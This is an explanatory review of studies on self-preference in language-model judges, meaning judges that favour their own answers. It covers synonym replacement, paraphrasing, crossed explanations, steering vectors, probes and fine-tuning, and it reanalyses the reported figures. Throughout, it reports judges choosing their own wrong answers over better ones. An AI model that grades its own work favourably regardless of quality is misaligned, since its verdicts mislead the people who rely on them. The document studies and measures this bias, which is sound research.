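In a separate prompt, Mahbub and Feng asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 judgments in the harmful cases, a judge's choice of which answer it had written correlated at 0.63 with its choice of the better answer (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.65). If judges had picked their own answer half the time in each test, this correlation would mean that the two choices matched on about 82% of pairs.

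Mahbub and Feng take this strong association as support for the recognition hypothesis, but it could also arise without any recognition of style. A judge that wrongly chose option C, and would choose C again, may judge the answer C to be correct and also guess that it wrote that answer. The two choices would then match because both follow from the same mistaken conclusion.

Other evidence on whether models can recognise their own text is mixed. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) found that models mostly failed to tell whether they had written a given text. They did only minimally better when told which systems might have written it, and still attributed text overwhelmingly to the GPT and Claude families. Pombal and colleagues split each judge's outputs by whether the judge identified them as its own. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, the self-preference ratio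 was 1.88 for the outputs that judges identified as their own and lower for the rest. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the correlation on QuALITY, because a judge might attribute to itself whatever code it considers correct.

### Replacing two words with synonyms

The first intervention is based on a method for detecting machine-written text. Some detectors make small edits to a text and measure how much a given model's perplexity on it changes. A large change suggests that the model wrote the text. Mahbub and Feng reasoned that a judge's recognition of its own text might be just as sensitive to small edits.

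Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, chose two words in the reasoning part of the judge's answer and replaced them with synonyms. It was meant to avoid very common words such as "the" and words that also appeared in the question. The rival's answer stayed as it was. The judges then repeated the recognition test and the comparison.

Recognition fell, most clearly in the larger models, and all five main judges became more accurate in the harmful cases. The change in preference was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The appendix gives exact figures for four additional judges, from Mistral, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Zhipu AI (Z.ai). The accuracy columns cover only the harmful cases, while the recognition columns cover all pairs.

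| Judge | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Recognition before (%) | Recognition after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

The gains run from 3 to 7 points. After the rewording, GLM-4.5-Air still chose its own wrong answer in 36.1% of the harmful cases, Mistral-Small in 66.5%, Kimi-K2 in 67.8% and GPT-OSS in 68.6%. Each of these rates is at least 90% of what it was before the rewording. The appendix gives no sample sizes or margins of error for these four judges, so part of a 3-point gain may be noise.

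Many of these errors probably come from poor judging in general rather than self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues applied the control comparison to three of the judges on QuALITY but reported no results for reworded answers, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reduced self-preference.

The table also fits the recognition hypothesis poorly. Mistral-Small had the largest gain in accuracy, although it had identified its own text only 8.3% of the time before the rewording. Random guessing between two answers would give 50%, so it seems to have usually attributed the rival's answer to itself. Yet it preferred its own wrong answers in 73% of the harmful cases. GPT-OSS's recognition fell three times as much as Mistral-Small's, but its accuracy rose less than half as much. The gains in accuracy therefore did not track the falls in recognition, though four judges are too few for a firm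 conclusion.

Rewording could reduce self-preference by making an answer less familiar to the judge, rather than by hiding who wrote it. Two unexpected words make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it, whether or not the model can identify the author.

### Whether the synonyms damaged the answers

If rewording made an answer worse, a judge would have good reason to vote against it. Mahbub and Feng checked for this drop in quality in two ways.

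The team first compared how each judge reacted to the rewording of its own answers with how it reacted when both answers came from other models. Both conditions used the same pairs of answers, with and without synonyms, and differed only in whether the judge had written the reworded answer. If the synonyms had simply lowered quality, judges that had written neither answer should have reacted about as strongly, but judges reacted significantly more to changes in their own answers. Judgments from OpenAI's o3, which the team used as a stand-in for human judgment, also showed little effect on quality.

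The team then hired 30 people through Upwork, a freelancing site, to compare 500 answers from five models with their reworded versions. Five people judged each pair without knowing which version was the original, for a total of 2,500 judgments. They showed no significant preference for either version in a binomial test.

2,500 independent votes would be enough to detect a departure of about 2 points from an even split. The five votes on each pair are not fully independent, so the smallest detectable departure is larger, at most about 4.4 points. The test could therefore have missed a small loss of quality, but not a large one. Together with the third-party comparison, this is good evidence that most of the effect depends on the judge having written the answer.

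The team also used the third-party comparison to assess three other ways of disguising an answer: replacing four words, adding spelling errors, and running the text through TAROT, an existing tool for hiding a writer's identity. For each method, they divided the change in a judge's votes on its own answers by the change in third-party votes. A high ratio means that the method disturbs self-preference with little effect on the apparent quality of the text. This seems a sensible standard for any rewording method, because a crude enough edit will always make a judge vote against its own answer.

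### The cost in correct verdicts

Making a judge less willing to choose its own answer improves its accuracy when that answer is wrong but reduces it when the answer is right. Mahbub and Feng therefore applied the same synonyms to pairs in which the judge's answer was correct, and calculated the change in accuracy over all pairs. Six of nine judges improved, by amounts ranging from 0.05 points for GLM-4.5-Air to 5.35 for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell by 0.26 points for Mistral-Small, 1.06 for Llama-4-Maverick and 2.80 for DeepSeek-V3.

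The total has two parts. If Acc is again the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, then

change in overall accuracy = (1 − Acc) × change where its answer was wrong + Acc × change where its answer was right.

DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose on pairs where its own answer was wrong, so its overall loss of 2.80 points must come from pairs where its answer was right. With Acc at 0.66, its accuracy on those pairs must have fallen by at least 2.80/0.66, or roughly 4 points. Mistral-Small gained 6.7 points in the harmful cases but ended slightly worse overall, so it too must have rejected more of its own correct answers.

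Mahbub and Feng conclude that synonym replacement preserves legitimate self-preference, which is true for some judges but not for these. A remedy that reduced every judge's preference for its own text by the same amount would help weak models, whose answers are usually worse, and harm strong models, whose answers are usually better. The results roughly follow this pattern. One of the smallest judges gained the most and DeepSeek-V3 lost the most, though Qwen2.5-7B fits less well because it gained only 0.49 points.

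Whether rewording is worthwhile depends on what the judge is used for. DeepSeek-V3 became less accurate, but it also chose its own answer less often, so its net bias must have shrunk by at least 2.8 points from the original 7 or so. Someone running a leaderboard might accept that, but someone using DeepSeek-V3 to check its own work would lose correct verdicts in exchange for a small improvement in the harmful cases.

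### Restyling code

To see whether the effect extended beyond reading comprehension, Mahbub and Feng used MBPP+, the same set of programming tasks as Chen, Wei and colleagues. As judges, Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B each compared their own faulty solutions with correct ones from six other models. Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrote the code in a different style, for example by making step-by-step instructions more declarative, but left the comments unchanged. The team discarded the 2% of rewrites whose output differed from the original's on the problem's test cases.

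Accuracy rose in eight of the 12 combinations of judge and rival and stayed the same in the other four, but the percentages suggest that the samples were very small. For instance, Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy against Llama-3.2-1B rose from 66.67% to 83.33%, which would match a change from four to five correct verdicts out of six. Even the largest group seems to contain only about 43 pairs.

Changes in recognition again did not match changes in accuracy. Recognition fell in seven of the 12 combinations, rose in two and did not change in three. The largest gain in accuracy, from 22.7% to 54.5%, came when Llama-3.3-70B judged its own code against GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Its recognition was 13.6% before the restyling and 14.3% after, so a loss of self-recognition probably did not cause the gain. The restyled solutions may simply have looked worse, but the paper reports no third-party comparison for code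 that would test this.

### When the judge paraphrases its rival

If replacing two words with synonyms helps a little, removing every difference in style should help more. For their second intervention, Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer while keeping its meaning. Both answers were then in the judge's own words, so the judge should no longer have been able to tell them apart by style.

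Contrary to what Mahbub and Feng expected, the judges identified their own answers more often than before, and chose their own wrong answers more often too. They conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, a judge picked the one whose claims it agreed with, both when asked which was better and when asked which it had written. They call this shared belief.

The rise in recognition casts doubt on the earlier correlation of 0.63. If judges can "recognise" an answer by its conclusion, the recognition test partly measures agreement, which should correlate with preference anyway. The result also counts against familiarity as the main cause of self-preference on this task. Paraphrasing should have made the rival's answer more predictable to the judge and therefore more attractive, but the rival lost votes.

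Another possible explanation is that any rewriting makes an answer slightly less convincing, for instance by blurring a detail that ties it to the passage. In both experiments, the answer that the team altered lost votes, whether it was the judge's own (synonyms) or the rival's (paraphrasing). The third-party comparison and the human study make this explanation unlikely when only two words are replaced with synonyms. But a full paraphrase changes much more, and the paper does not report the same checks for it. Until uninvolved judges evaluate the paraphrased answers, shared belief is a plausible but not established explanation of the paraphrasing result.

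### A neutral style for both answers

One way around this problem is to have a third model rewrite both answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite pairs of answers to AlpacaEval's open-ended instructions, giving both answers in a pair the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel that supplied the reference labels, and report that the rewriting changed the content very little.

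They measure the net bias. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, the bias fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when both answers were in the attractive style. For the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, it fell from 3.3 to 1.4. Both reductions are around 60%, proportionally far larger than any reduction from using synonyms, though the measures and tasks differ.

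If the team's model of judging is roughly right, the rewording reduced the judge's bias and did not just make the answers more alike. The model gives the probability that a judge chooses its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the judge's bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would choose it with probability σ(δ). With b = 0.5, the gap between these two probabilities is about 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but only about 4 when the judge's answer is much better (δ = 2). Making the answers more alike should therefore have increased the measured bias if b had stayed the same, but the measured bias fell.

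A common style helped here, whereas judge paraphrasing backfired on QuALITY. One reason is that the rewriting treated both answers alike, so any damage affected both. Another is that an answer to an open-ended request often has no single conclusion for the judge to accept or reject, so once style was removed, the judge had less reason left to favour its own answer.

If DeepSeek-V3 rewords every answer, a leaderboard for open-ended tasks no longer measures how well the competing models write. This is a drawback because good writing is part of what people want from a chatbot.

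### Crossing one model's choice with the other's reasoning

Mahbub and Feng next tested whether the judge favours its own conclusion or its own writing style. They paired the judge's wrong option with an explanation written by the rival, and the rival's correct option with an explanation written by the judge. The judge should stay with its original option if it favours its own conclusion, and switch if it favours its own style.

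The three larger judges, Llama-4-Scout, Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the explanation for it. The two smaller judges became less accurate, because the rival's explanation reinforced their original mistake. Mahbub and Feng infer that strong models recognise their own writing and favour it even when it contradicts their original choice.

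Differences in the quality of the explanations could produce the same results. A strong model probably writes a good explanation for the correct option, and a weaker rival writes a worse one for the wrong option, so a good judge should switch to the correct option. A small model may explain the correct option poorly while a stronger rival defends the wrong one persuasively, so the small model's accuracy as a judge should fall. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness, tone or length. Third-party verdicts on the crossed pairs would have helped, as they did with the synonyms.

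The experiment shows that a different explanation could lead the larger judges away from the option they had first chosen. This leaves some room for remedies that act on how a judge weighs arguments.

### The argument that self-preference cannot be eliminated

From these results Mahbub and Feng draw a general conclusion, that complete elimination of self-preference is impossible. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

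1. To decide which of two answers is correct, a judge has to rely on what it takes to be correct.
2. The judge's own answer usually states exactly that.
3. When the judge is mistaken, it will therefore tend to choose its own wrong answer, even if nothing in the wording reveals who wrote it.
4. Preventing this would require verdicts that do not depend on the judge's beliefs, and such verdicts would be useless.

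They suggest a more modest goal, which is to stop judges from relying too heavily on their prior beliefs.

The argument is sound given the paper's definition of harmful self-preference, which covers every case in which a judge chooses its own inferior answer. Under that definition, a judge is free of the bias only if it never makes this mistake, and any fallible judge might make it. The conclusion is therefore less striking than it sounds, since it means only that a judge that is sometimes wrong about a question will sometimes be wrong about the answers to it.

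The modest goal is also harder to specify than it looks. DeepSeek-V3's own answer was right in 66% of the pairs where exactly one answer was correct. Before a judge with that accuracy reads either explanation, the odds are about 2 to 1 that its own answer is right. To get as many verdicts right as possible, it should switch only when the explanations favour the other answer by more than 2 to 1. If the explanations gave no evidence of which answer was right, its best policy would be to choose its own every time. It would then be right in 66% of pairs, with a harmful rate of 100% and a net bias of 34 points, even if it had no preference for its own text.

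A stronger model should need even stronger evidence to switch. If its answer is right in 90% of such pairs, it should switch only when the evidence favours the other answer by more than 9 to 1. Some of the rise in harmful self-preference among capable models may therefore come from reasonably relying on conclusions that are usually correct. DeepSeek-V3 chose itself in 73% of pairs when it deserved 66%, but that does not by itself show that it relied too much on its beliefs. Showing that would require pairs in which the evidence in front of the judge justified switching and it still did not switch.

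### Favouritism or ordinary error

A judge that agrees with its own mistaken conclusion is making an ordinary error. It shows favouritism only if it supports its own answer more than an answer from another source that reaches the same conclusion.

The control comparison comes close to testing this when it is restricted to substitutes with the same wrong answer. Of the 11 judges in Roytburg and colleagues' appendix, three large ones still favoured their own answers. The other eight had surpluses at or below zero, so they show no sign of favouritism beyond agreement with the conclusion. The three large judges' preference also reflects something besides agreement, and the impossibility argument does not show that this part cannot be removed.

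On QuALITY itself, Roytburg and colleagues' results vary by judge in much the same way. Llama-4-Scout's surplus was positive against all four rivals, between 5.8 and 8.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's and Qwen2.5-7B's were negative against all of theirs. These substitutes did not have to share the judge's wrong option, so Llama-4-Scout's surplus may partly reflect shared belief. The comparison also did not include DeepSeek-V3 or Llama-4-Maverick as judges, and these were two of the three judges in which Mahbub and Feng had found harmful self-preference.

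Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested authorship more directly by asking whether a model that wrote a draft accepts a correction to it less often than a fresh model does. A program had verified that each correction was right. They found no self-preference in four mid-tier model families, but their test could not rule out effects smaller than 13 points, including a surplus the size of Llama-4-Scout's.

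A further way to separate favouritism from belief is to use texts that leave nothing to disagree about. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film. A person had written one description and a model the other, and both worked from the same facts. Five models served as writers and as judges, which gives a grid of 25 combinations for each type of item. Żatuchin fitted

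share choosing the model's text = average + writer effect + judge effect + γ (only where the writer and the judge are the same model).

The writer effect accounts for how much the judges as a group like a model's text, and the judge effect accounts for how much a judge likes model-written text in general. The remainder, γ, is the extra support a model gives its own text. Over 21,828 choices, γ was 1.9 percentage points, and 17 of the 120 possible ways of matching judges to writers produced a value at least as high (p = 0.14). The design would almost certainly have detected an effect of 5 points. The models strongly preferred model-written text to human text, but they liked one another's text about as much as their own.

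For comparison, Żatuchin applied the same method to an experiment by Tan and colleagues, in which models answered questions using two background passages. A model had written one passage from its existing beliefs, and the other came from a search. Here γ was much larger, at 0.148 on that study's own measure of bias. Żatuchin points out that a model's own passage restates its beliefs, so a preference for its own text cannot be distinguished from agreement with those beliefs. Models also favoured passages by others in the same family almost as much as their own. The average bias was 0.595 for a model's own passages, 0.555 for those by other models in its family and 0.393 for those by models from other families.

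The contrast suggests that much apparent self-preference on factual questions is the judge agreeing with the answer. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two experiments differ in more than whether the judge holds a belief, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the result is relevant to its business.

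Evidence from newer models partly conflicts with this. Ansari and colleagues had eight models conduct simulated consultations with a patient and then rank all eight conversations with the models' names hidden. Judges placed their own model's conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the other judges did, with no clear difference by conversation length (p = 0.17). If agreement about the diagnosis caused the preference, the preference should have grown as the consultation went on, because in the shortest version the doctor had spoken only once, usually too early for a diagnosis. The judges may have shared their own model's beliefs about how to begin a consultation, or they may have liked its familiar manner of speaking. Rewriting the doctor's lines would help distinguish these explanations, but the judges in that study read the original wording.

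## Changing the judge's internal activations

Researchers can also leave both answers as they are and change the judge's activations while it reads them. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and its activations are the numbers each layer produces for every token. Llama-3.1-8B, the judge in the main experiment below, produces 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers. A steering vector is another list of 4,096 numbers, which researchers multiply by a chosen strength and add to the activations at one layer. The later layers then work from the altered numbers, so the verdict may change even though the prompt and the model's weights (the values fixed in training) stay the same.

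Unlike replacing words with synonyms, this requires access to the judge's internals, so only the developer can steer a closed model.

### Steering self-recognition

The first vector of this kind controlled self-recognition. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, showed the model one text at a time and asked whether it had written the text. The model could tell its own text from human text on three of four collections, with accuracies between 57% and 66%. When it compared two texts of equal length, it could barely tell its own writing from that of other AI models. Its answers correlated only weakly with perplexity (at most 0.16), which is evidence against the idea that self-recognition is based on familiarity, at least in this model.

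The vector is the difference between the model's average activations for its own texts and for texts written by people. It was computed from 290 pairs, one text of each kind, for which the model had identified both authors correctly. The part of the difference that merely made certain answer words, such as "Yes" or "A", more likely was removed. Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16 made the model claim every text as its own, and subtracting it made the model disown every text, so the vector controlled the model's claims without making them more accurate.

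Ackerman and Panickssery could also change the model's answer by altering only the activations on the text it was asked about. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) found otherwise in the larger Llama-3.1-70B. Steering at every token moved the probability that the model claimed to have written a summary from about 0.99 to 0.05, but the effect came from tokens outside the summary, such as the instructions. That test used only 20 summaries by the model and 20 by people.

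In *Manipulating Self-Preference in LLMs*, Nguyen, Barzdukas and colleagues (2025) applied the method to preference. Llama-3.1-8B compared its own news summaries with those of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and preferred its own 77.5% of the time. The team built 320 vectors, one for each combination of layer and token position. The best vector, at layer 12, turned about 85% of the votes for GPT-3.5 into votes for the judge's own summaries. Applied in the other direction, it reversed only about 26% of the votes that the team considered biased. Instead of reference labels, the team used the two models' similar scores on a general knowledge test, so it could not tell which reversals were corrections.

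### Two ways to build the vector

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, added reference labels and a second way of building the vector. Their first method, contrastive activation addition, takes the difference between two averages, as in the work on self-recognition:

v = (1/|X₊|) × Σ h(p₊, c₊) − (1/|X₋|) × Σ h(p₋, c₋).

X₊ is the set of examples where the judge's verdict was unbiased, and X₋ is the set where it was biased. Each example has a prompt p and the judge's reply c, and h(p, c) stands for the activations at the chosen layer. If a model had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) in the unbiased examples and (1, 2) in the biased ones, the vector would be their difference, (2, −1). Applying it at a strength of 0.5 would add 1 to the first activation and subtract 0.5 from the second.

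The second method finds the vector by gradient descent, which adjusts its numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces a measure of error called the loss. The loss here is

L = −log P(Y₊ | X; h) − log(1 − P(Y₋ | X; h)).

In this formula, X is the prompt, h is now the vector itself, Y₊ is a vote for the rival's summary and Y₋ is the judge's original, biased vote for its own. If the judge votes for its own summary with a probability of 0.8 and for the rival's with 0.2, the loss is about 3.2. If the vector changes these probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.2. The team took 20 such steps at layer 14, using only the 20% of harmful cases in which the judge favoured itself most strongly, and left the model's weights unchanged.

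### The test on news summaries

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-3.5 each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles, and Llama chose between the two summaries of each article. Three other models, Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supplied the reference labels by majority vote. Llama and the panel saw every pair in both orders, and the team discarded pairs where the order affected the verdict.

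One version of the prompt hid who had written each summary. The other identified the writers and asked the judge to take its own writing preferences into account, which comes close to inviting self-preference.

Barzdukas and colleagues used the panel's labels to sort the remaining verdicts into harmful self-preference, legitimate self-preference and correct votes for the rival. They left out the pairs where the judge wrongly rejected its own summary, so the test does not show whether steering would correct that error.

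They compared the vectors with two simpler remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs, with the advice to choose its own summary only if it was objectively better. The other was fine-tuning by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. Its standard loss is

L = −log σ(β × [log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋))]),

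where y₊ is the preferred output, y₋ the rejected one, π the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, and σ the same function as before, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, here 0.1, controls how closely the model must stay to the original. In this experiment the outputs were verdicts, and the preferred one was the panel's. Training used examples from all three groups, with authorship hidden, and adjusted a small set of added weights.

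The table gives the flip rates reported in the paper. A good remedy would have a high rate in the first column of numbers and low rates in the other two.

| Intervention | Harmful self-preference | Correct votes for the rival | Legitimate self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
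| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the harmful votes, the figure in the paper's abstract. But the four vectors also reversed 47% to 93% of the correct votes for the judge's own summary and 20% to 83% of the correct votes for the rival's. Fine-tuning corrected only about half of the harmful votes, but it reversed far fewer of the correct ones.

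The averaged vectors had roughly the effect of pushing every vote towards GPT-3.5. They reversed nearly all of the judge's votes for itself, whether or not its summary was better, and left most votes for GPT-3.5 unchanged. For example, a judge might give its own summary a probability of 0.75 when that summary is worse and 0.80 when it is better. A push strong enough to bring 0.75 below 0.5 will probably bring 0.80 below 0.5 too.

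The way the team built these vectors may explain this. In every biased example, the judge chose its own summary. If it chose the rival's summary in most of the unbiased examples, the difference between the averages would mainly reflect which summary the judge chose, and only partly whether the choice was fair. Comparing the judge's harmful choices of its own summary with its legitimate ones would avoid this problem.

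### Corrections and new errors

Suppose each of the three groups has 100 cases. The judge starts with 200 correct verdicts out of 300. It chooses its own summary 200 times, although that summary is better only 100 times. Applying the flip rates gives the following totals.

| Intervention | Verdicts corrected | Verdicts broken | Correct verdicts afterwards | Times the judge chose itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
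| Fine-tuning (DPO) | 49 | 19 | 230 | 148 |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 97 | 200 | 106 |
| Averaged vector, authorship hidden | 97 | 110 | 187 | 39 |
| Averaged vector, authorship shown | 97 | 113 | 184 | 30 |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23 | 161 | 62 | 182 |

The best vector corrects 97 wrong verdicts but makes 97 correct ones wrong, so the judge's accuracy doesn't change. Fine-tuning corrects 30 more verdicts than it makes wrong. With the worst vector, the judge gets 62 verdicts right, compared with about 150 for random guessing.

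The last column can make a vector look better than it is. With the best vector, the judge chooses itself 106 times, close to the 100 times it should, so its net bias falls from 33 percentage points to 2, but its accuracy does not improve. Barzdukas and colleagues present a similar result as a success because steering moved the judge's average probability of choosing itself towards the panel's figure. Such a vector could still help a leaderboard that only counts wins.

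#### How common each kind of case was

Assuming equal group sizes probably overstates how well the vectors work. The flip-rate table doesn't give the sizes, but another result in the paper narrows the range. Human evaluators checked 283 of the panel's labels and agreed with 80.2% of them overall. They agreed with 84.7% in the legitimate group, 90.5% where judge and panel had both chosen the rival, and 43.8% in the harmful group. Because the overall rate is a weighted average of the three group rates, harmful cases must have made up between 11% and 22% of the total.

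If the flip rates come from the same mix of cases, the best vector lost between 18 and 31 correct verdicts per 100 cases. For fine-tuning, the result was between a loss of 4 and a gain of 5. When most verdicts are already correct, a remedy that acts on all of them must very rarely overturn a correct one.

Even the fine-tuning result may be too favourable. The paper describes no separate test set, and the team trained the judge on examples from all three groups, so the judge may have done well partly because it had already seen the cases. The same concern applies to the optimised vectors and the harmful cases. The table also has no margins of error, and the harmful group may contain only about 30 to 60 cases, since it makes up at most 22% of the 283 labels.

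#### Whether the harmful votes were harmful

A more basic problem is that people agreed with the panel in only 43.8% of the supposedly harmful cases and sided with Llama in the rest. By their standard, a vector that reverses 97 out of 100 such votes would correct about 42 and make about 55 correct votes wrong, assuming it is equally likely to reverse both kinds.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that the panel struggled with these ambiguous cases, but still consider the labels reasonable overall. The high agreement elsewhere supports that view of the panel in general, but gives little support for the labels in the harmful group, which the team used to build the vectors and to measure their success. Two competent one-sentence summaries of a news story may differ very little, so a vote against the panel's choice is then weak evidence of bias. Several members of the team later worked on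 the control comparison of Roytburg and colleagues, but *Breaking the Mirror* has no such check.

### The warning prompt and a misread result

The row for the warning prompt is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which reports "0% flips" for prompting. If the numbers in that row are flip rates, the warning reversed every legitimate vote and none of the harmful ones. Because the judge had voted for itself in both groups, it would have had to distinguish legitimate votes from harmful ones perfectly and then reverse only the legitimate ones.

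A mix-up in the table seems more likely. Elsewhere the paper defines stability as the share of correct votes that stay the same. If the last two figures in the row follow that definition, the warning preserved 88% of the correct votes for the rival and all of the legitimate votes, and corrected no harmful ones. That roughly fits the text. The row for fine-tuning cannot follow the same definition, because training on the panel's verdicts would then have reversed about 90% of the votes that already matched them.

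On this reading, the warning had almost no effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result when models chose between candidates or technologies associated with themselves or with others. Telling the models to be "neutral and unbiased" made no difference in five of six studies.

In a later paper, Mahbub and Feng misread another part of the table. They write that steering reversed legitimate self-preference "from 0.47% to 0.93%", and conclude that it flipped roughly half of all correct decisions. The two numbers are proportions, so they mean 47% and 93%, and they come from two different vectors, not from before and after steering. The optimised vector flipped 47% of legitimate self-preference votes with authorship hidden, and the averaged vector flipped 93% with authorship shown. The average flip rate across the four vectors was 76%. Mahbub and Feng are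 right that steering can make a judge less accurate, but the damage to legitimate votes was mostly worse than they say.

### One direction or several

Adding a fixed vector reversed nearly all of the harmful votes, so Barzdukas and colleagues infer that the bias is at least partly linear, meaning that it corresponds to movement along a direction in activation space. The same vectors also disrupted correct votes, which they take as evidence that self-preference lies along several directions or has a nonlinear form. Another abstract of *Breaking the Mirror*, under a different subtitle, makes the stronger claim that the approach "finds linear representations" of the bias.

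A single direction that means something like "choose my own summary" would be enough to produce most of the averaged vectors' side effects, since pushing against it reverses the judge's votes for itself, whether deserved or not. The optimised vectors are harder to explain this way because they also reversed many votes for the rival. They may just have disturbed the judge. The usual check is to add a random vector of the same length, but the paper reports no such test.

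Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, ran this test on other biases. They studied judges that score one answer at a time, mainly Llama-3.1-8B again, and changed only superficial features, such as the answer's length or a note that most reviewers had liked it. Steering along the direction for a bias reproduced biased scores on unaltered answers, and steering the opposite way brought biased scores back to nearly normal. Random vectors of equal length had at most a tenth of the effect. Each type of bias occupied about three to five directions. The vector for a different bias had less than half the effect of the matching vector but at least 2.8 times that of a random one, so the biases seem to overlap only partly.

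This makes it plausible that self-preference also involves several directions, but Xu and colleagues did not study self-preference. The closest of the seven biases they studied was the effect of labels such as "GPT-4:" at the start of an answer. They call their steering a causal probe and do not propose it as a way to remove bias from judges.

Changing a judge's verdict also does not show how the judge reached it. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims: that a classifier can read some information from the activations, that changing those activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used the information to decide. Steering supports only the second claim. A stricter test of the third is to remove the direction and see whether the bias goes away. Ackerman and Panickssery did this for self-recognition, and the model became much less likely to claim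 authorship. Nguyen and colleagues listed the same test for self-preference among their next steps, but *Breaking the Mirror* does not report such a test.

Removing a direction that can steer a model's choices may have little effect on them. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found such a direction in Google's Gemma-3-27B. Removing it left 98–99% of the model's choices unchanged, while removing random directions had a larger effect. The model may have represented the preference in several places, so removing one made little difference.

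A direction can also separate two kinds of case well but steer the model poorly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B handles conflicting instructions. Steering with the direction that best separated the cases raised the paper's measure of success only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. Steering with the average of the directions from four separate classifiers raised it to 0.530. So if an averaged vector fails to remove a bias cleanly, that is weak evidence that the bias is nonlinear, because another direction might work better.

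The experiment shows that a simple edit can overcome the judge's preference for its own summaries, but it doesn't identify a component that represents only unfair preference. Such a component may not exist if harmful and legitimate votes often come from the same process, as the argument about shared belief suggests.

### Reading the activations instead

Mukherjee and Sitaram left the judge unchanged and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the better answer from the judge's activations. On LLMBar, a benchmark with answers that look better but are worse, the verdicts of 50 open models agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, averaged over both orders of the answers. The probe agreed 84.6% of the time. Much of the probe's accuracy came from superficial features such as length, since the shorter answer is usually the better one on this benchmark. After they removed the influence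 of these features, the probe still agreed 68.6% of the time.

If this holds for self-preference, a judge that votes for its own inferior answer may still carry information about which answer is better. A probe trained on such pairs could use that information without pushing every vote in one direction. However, the study did not test judges on their own answers, and the probe's advantage varied by task. On JudgeBench, the probe did no better than the judge's verdict averaged over both answer orders. Training the probe also requires human labels, which are scarce for the open-ended tasks where they would be most useful.

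The same study was more successful at locating position bias. It traced 33% to 54% of that bias to particular attention heads (components that carry information from one token to another), compared with about 3% for random heads. Position bias is an easier target because a judge should always ignore the order of the answers, but it cannot ignore its own opinion of them in the same way. *SteerRM* (2026) also targets a superficial property, suppressing features connected with formatting inside reward models, the models that score answers during training.

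### Training the judge

Fine-tuning was the only remedy in *Breaking the Mirror* that improved accuracy in the worked example, but it can do more damage than steering. *Shifting Perspectives* (2025) applied both methods to social biases in Mistral 7B. Steering lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by 3.9%, while fine-tuning lowered it by 23.4%. Those figures measure damage to general ability. Barzdukas and colleagues measured damage to the same judging task, so a method could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

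Fine-tuning for other purposes can also reduce self-preference. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) trained Llama models on text from various sources and then had them judge summaries of 100 news articles. Two of the models started with self-preference scores of 0.258 and 0.238. Fine-tuning lowered the scores in every case, and human-written text lowered them most. This fits the familiarity explanation, since training on human text should make a model's former style less predictable to it. The scores don't show whether the judges also became more accurate.

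The more recent *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains judges against 12 biases at once, but self-preference is not one of them. The method takes pairs of answers that people have compared and adds a superficially appealing feature, such as an invented citation or a confident tone, to the worse one. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward the judge for still choosing the better answer. The paper reports substantially less bias with little loss of general judging ability.

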